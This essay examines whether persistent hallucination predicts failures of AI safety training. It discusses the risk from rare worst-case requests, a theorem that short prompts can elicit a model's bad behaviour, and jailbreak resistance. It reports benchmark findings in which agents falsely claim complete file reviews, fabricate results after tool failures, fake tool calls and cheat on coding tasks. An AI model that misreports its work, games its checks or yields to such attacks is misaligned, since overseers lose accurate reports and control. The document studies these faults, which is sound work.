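Developers want fewer hallucinations, but they also weigh cost and adoption. "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption," the software executive Tim Sanders says in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). Astral Codex Ten similarly describes companies reducing hallucinations to "acceptable" levels before release. The remaining hallucination rate therefore partly reflects how many right answers a developer will give up to make the model abstain more often, so it doesn't measure the best that training can do.

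Developers face a similar choice in safety training, where stricter training can make a model refuse requests it should answer. If developers have chosen their models' hallucination rate, its persistence is weaker evidence about what training can achieve, but still evidence about what companies will accept under commercial pressure.

The second step holds for short questions with known answers, but less so for long replies, where someone has to compare each claim with its source. Progress seems to have been greatest where checking is easiest. Recent models rarely invent academic references, for example, but even with web search they often make claims that their sources don't support.

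That pattern weakens the third step, since it suggests that training works well on faults developers can easily detect. But it supports the conclusion, because many unsafe actions by agents are harder to detect than a fake reference. Greenblatt expects the same pattern in exaggerated reports of work. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, but thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks very difficult to check.

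If persistent hallucination is treated as evidence that training is weak, and falling hallucination as evidence only that developers fix what they can see, no result could count against the argument. The claim that developers fix what they can see does lead to a testable prediction that hard-to-measure faults will decline more slowly than easily measured ones. Greenblatt's evidence for this is mainly his own experience with two Claude models on unusually difficult tasks.

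The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that hallucination and compliance with harmful requests are equally hard to remove. Rewards cannot teach a model a fact it never saw, but a model can refuse a harmful request without such a fact if it recognises the harm. To abstain from answering, a model must recognise that it lacks knowledge, whereas a harmful request is present in the prompt. The internal signals that researchers have found for harm may therefore be easier to train on than those for ignorance.

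This difference is largest for blunt requests. An attacker can disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts, and an agent may not know which actions its user has authorised. In these cases, refusal also depends on information the model lacks or fails to connect.

The two kinds of training also share weaknesses. Both reward what a grader can see, and both have to work on inputs that the training didn't include. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chats but not in tests of agents, so the chat results alone would have suggested that the training had worked.

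This is more direct evidence than hallucination, since it concerns safety training itself. Studies of a shared internal cause have conflicting results, so they don't settle the matter either. Persistent hallucination is a reason to doubt that a few years of effort will remove a fault, but it can't be used to estimate how often safety training will fail.

### From an average to the worst case

The conclusion has better support from the number of times people use a model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply on 0.1% of attempts. If 1,000 attempts are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is

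1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a model succeeds on 99.9% of attempts and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts is over 99.99%. An average of 99.9% can be excellent if each failure causes a small, separate harm, but inadequate if one failure could be catastrophic. The average doesn't reflect this difference, because a wrong birthday and a usable recipe for a weapon each count as one failure.

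Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure, and attackers learn from their results. For example, two models could both fail on 0.1% of requests on average, but Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing on each request, while Model B always fails on one specific request in every 1,000 and never on the others.

| Situation | Chance that A fails at least once | Chance that B fails at least once |
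|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests chosen at random | 63% | 63% |
| One random request, repeated 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| One attempt by someone who knows B's weak request | 0.1% | 100% |

Repeating one ordinary request makes B look much safer than A. But once an attacker finds B's weak request, everyone who learns of it can succeed on the first try. The 63% figure can therefore be too high for people who repeat similar harmless requests and far too low for people who share jailbreaks.

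Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate these differences. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the requests have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each request once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

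A few requests with unusually high probabilities often account for most of the risk, and a small test may miss all of them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest probability, *p*, grows with the number of requests. They fit a curve to the ten riskiest requests in a test, assuming that −log *p* falls by the same proportion each time the number of requests increases tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces a dangerous reply 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the rate will be about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each might see no failures and miss this trend.

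Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem, but a factor of ten could be the difference between a tolerable risk and an intolerable one. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt to a model's replies.

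### What the elicitation theorem proves

Some researchers make a stronger claim about attackers, which is that they can always find a prompt that works. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this by treating a model as a mixture of two components:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. Safety training is meant to make α small.

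In the proof, each sentence of the prompt is evidence for either the model's bad component, P₋, or its good component, P₊. A sentence that is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ increases the weight of P₋. The average strength of this evidence is β (beta), and each sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^β, which is about 150 if β is 5. Starting from odds of one in a billion, four such sentences raise the odds to about one to two, and a fifth raises them to about 70 to one.

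The theorem guarantees that some prompt with the following number of sentences will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋:

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is the remaining gap between the two on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives an attack length of about five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences, as does generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one. Safety training therefore lengthens the attack but doesn't make it impossible.

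This depends on demanding assumptions. The bad component must have some weight, it must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and its sentences must keep distinguishing it from the good component. A model that occasionally writes a harmful sentence and then corrects itself may lack a component that stays harmful. The popular summary leaves out these conditions and says only that a prompt can elicit any behaviour with some probability.

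Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, an open chat model. They couldn't extract its bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as prompts. About three sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour. But the behaviours were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and expressing an attitude is much easier than giving correct instructions for a weapon. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will produce a long and accurate plan.

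An attacker still has to find the prompt and get it past any filters. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing groups of agents, takes this theorem and similar results to show that training and filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee safety on their own. It also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that filtering prompts is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. That proof limits what a filter can guarantee in every case, but doesn't show how often a good filter fails in practice.

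The theorem can also apply to honesty if a model's honesty meets the same assumptions. It may therefore limit several kinds of training, but it isn't evidence that hallucination and jailbreaks have a common cause. For safety, the useful measure is how much effort an attack requires, and the theorem only covers whether an attack exists.

### Models' reports about their own work

Hallucination affects safety testing more directly when testers rely on a model's account of what it did. An agent might report that it checked every file for security flaws or stayed within its permissions. If that report is made up, the tester may wrongly record a success.

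Smyth and colleagues measured this in OverclaimBench, where agents review sets of files for tasks such as auditing security, checking mathematical proofs and deciding whether to release payment software. Every set was small enough for the model to process at once, and every prompt included an instruction to describe the scope of the review. The researchers then compared the agent's report with a log of what it had read. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

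Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. They falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the unopened files in another 27.5%, so about 80% were misleading. The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
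|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The false claims hid real mistakes. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

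It's hard to blame these reports on missing knowledge, because the agent's context already contained a record of which files it had opened. An agent might still lose track of that record. A reader of Redwood Research's post asks how anyone can tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Greenblatt finds that when he asks a model directly whether it completed all of its instructions, it typically admits that it didn't. That suggests the information is often available to the model, even if it doesn't use it when writing its report.

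The measured rates come from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, which would discourage models from admitting gaps. After o3, OpenAI began training models to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the three later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. That training may not have carried over because the review tasks were long but possible.

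A narrower fix has worked much better. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, tools that returned no usable answer. When a tool returned an error, the model reported it honestly every time. But when a tool returned a success status with a redacted value, 45% of replies either presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. Across all types of failure, 14.1% of replies were dishonest in one of these ways. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering reduced this to 0.87%.

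That change was an instruction rather than training, and it addressed one well-defined fault, but it weakens the idea that fabrication is always hard to correct. Giving the model a clear way to report failure seems to have mattered more than asking it to rely on its tools.

Some fabricated reports come partly from the software around a model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models made no successful tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the software ended the run before the tool could act. The answer stated what the model expected the tool to return. Changing the software could prevent many of these failures without further training.

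Hallucination also affects research that people might use to make AI safer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a test in which research agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of inspected cases. Developers who give safety experiments to such agents need to check the underlying data as well as the written conclusions.

### What developers and regulators could do

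Developers could report the risk from the worst requests alongside the average. They could sample many replies to the riskiest test requests, forecast how the risk grows with use, and keep updating that forecast after release. This would reveal weaknesses that an average hides, but it would cost more, and a forecast from ordinary use could understate the risk from attackers. Regulators would do better to set limits based on how severe each harm is and how much effort it takes to cause than to require that no prompt ever cause a failure, because that rule could block models whose remaining failures do little harm.

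Regulators could also refuse to accept an agent's own report as proof of what it did, and require developers to compare it with logs. OverclaimBench strongly supports this, because the final reports alone would have hidden most of the incomplete reviews. But logs can only show that an agent opened a file, not that it understood it, and agents can sometimes tamper with logs. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The logs therefore need to come from a system that the agent can't alter.

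A high hallucination rate can be treated as a safety warning, perhaps even as a reason to delay release, but it is weak evidence about whether a model will refuse dangerous requests. A developer could lower the rate by making the model abstain more, without improving its resistance to jailbreaks. The rate is more useful for judging reliability, since hallucination tests are cheap to run and a model that invents results is a poor choice for work that nobody will check. Regulators should use hallucination rates to decide how far to trust a model's answers and reports, and ask for attack tests if they want to know how well it resists jailbreaks.

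Developers could also release a model in stages, starting with fewer users and restricted tools. That limits the number of attempts while they try to find and fix rare failures. But it delays the benefits to everyone else, and the early users may not include the most determined attackers. Staged release works best when a developer can still withdraw access or add a filter. It offers much less protection for an open model, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it after someone discovers a serious flaw.
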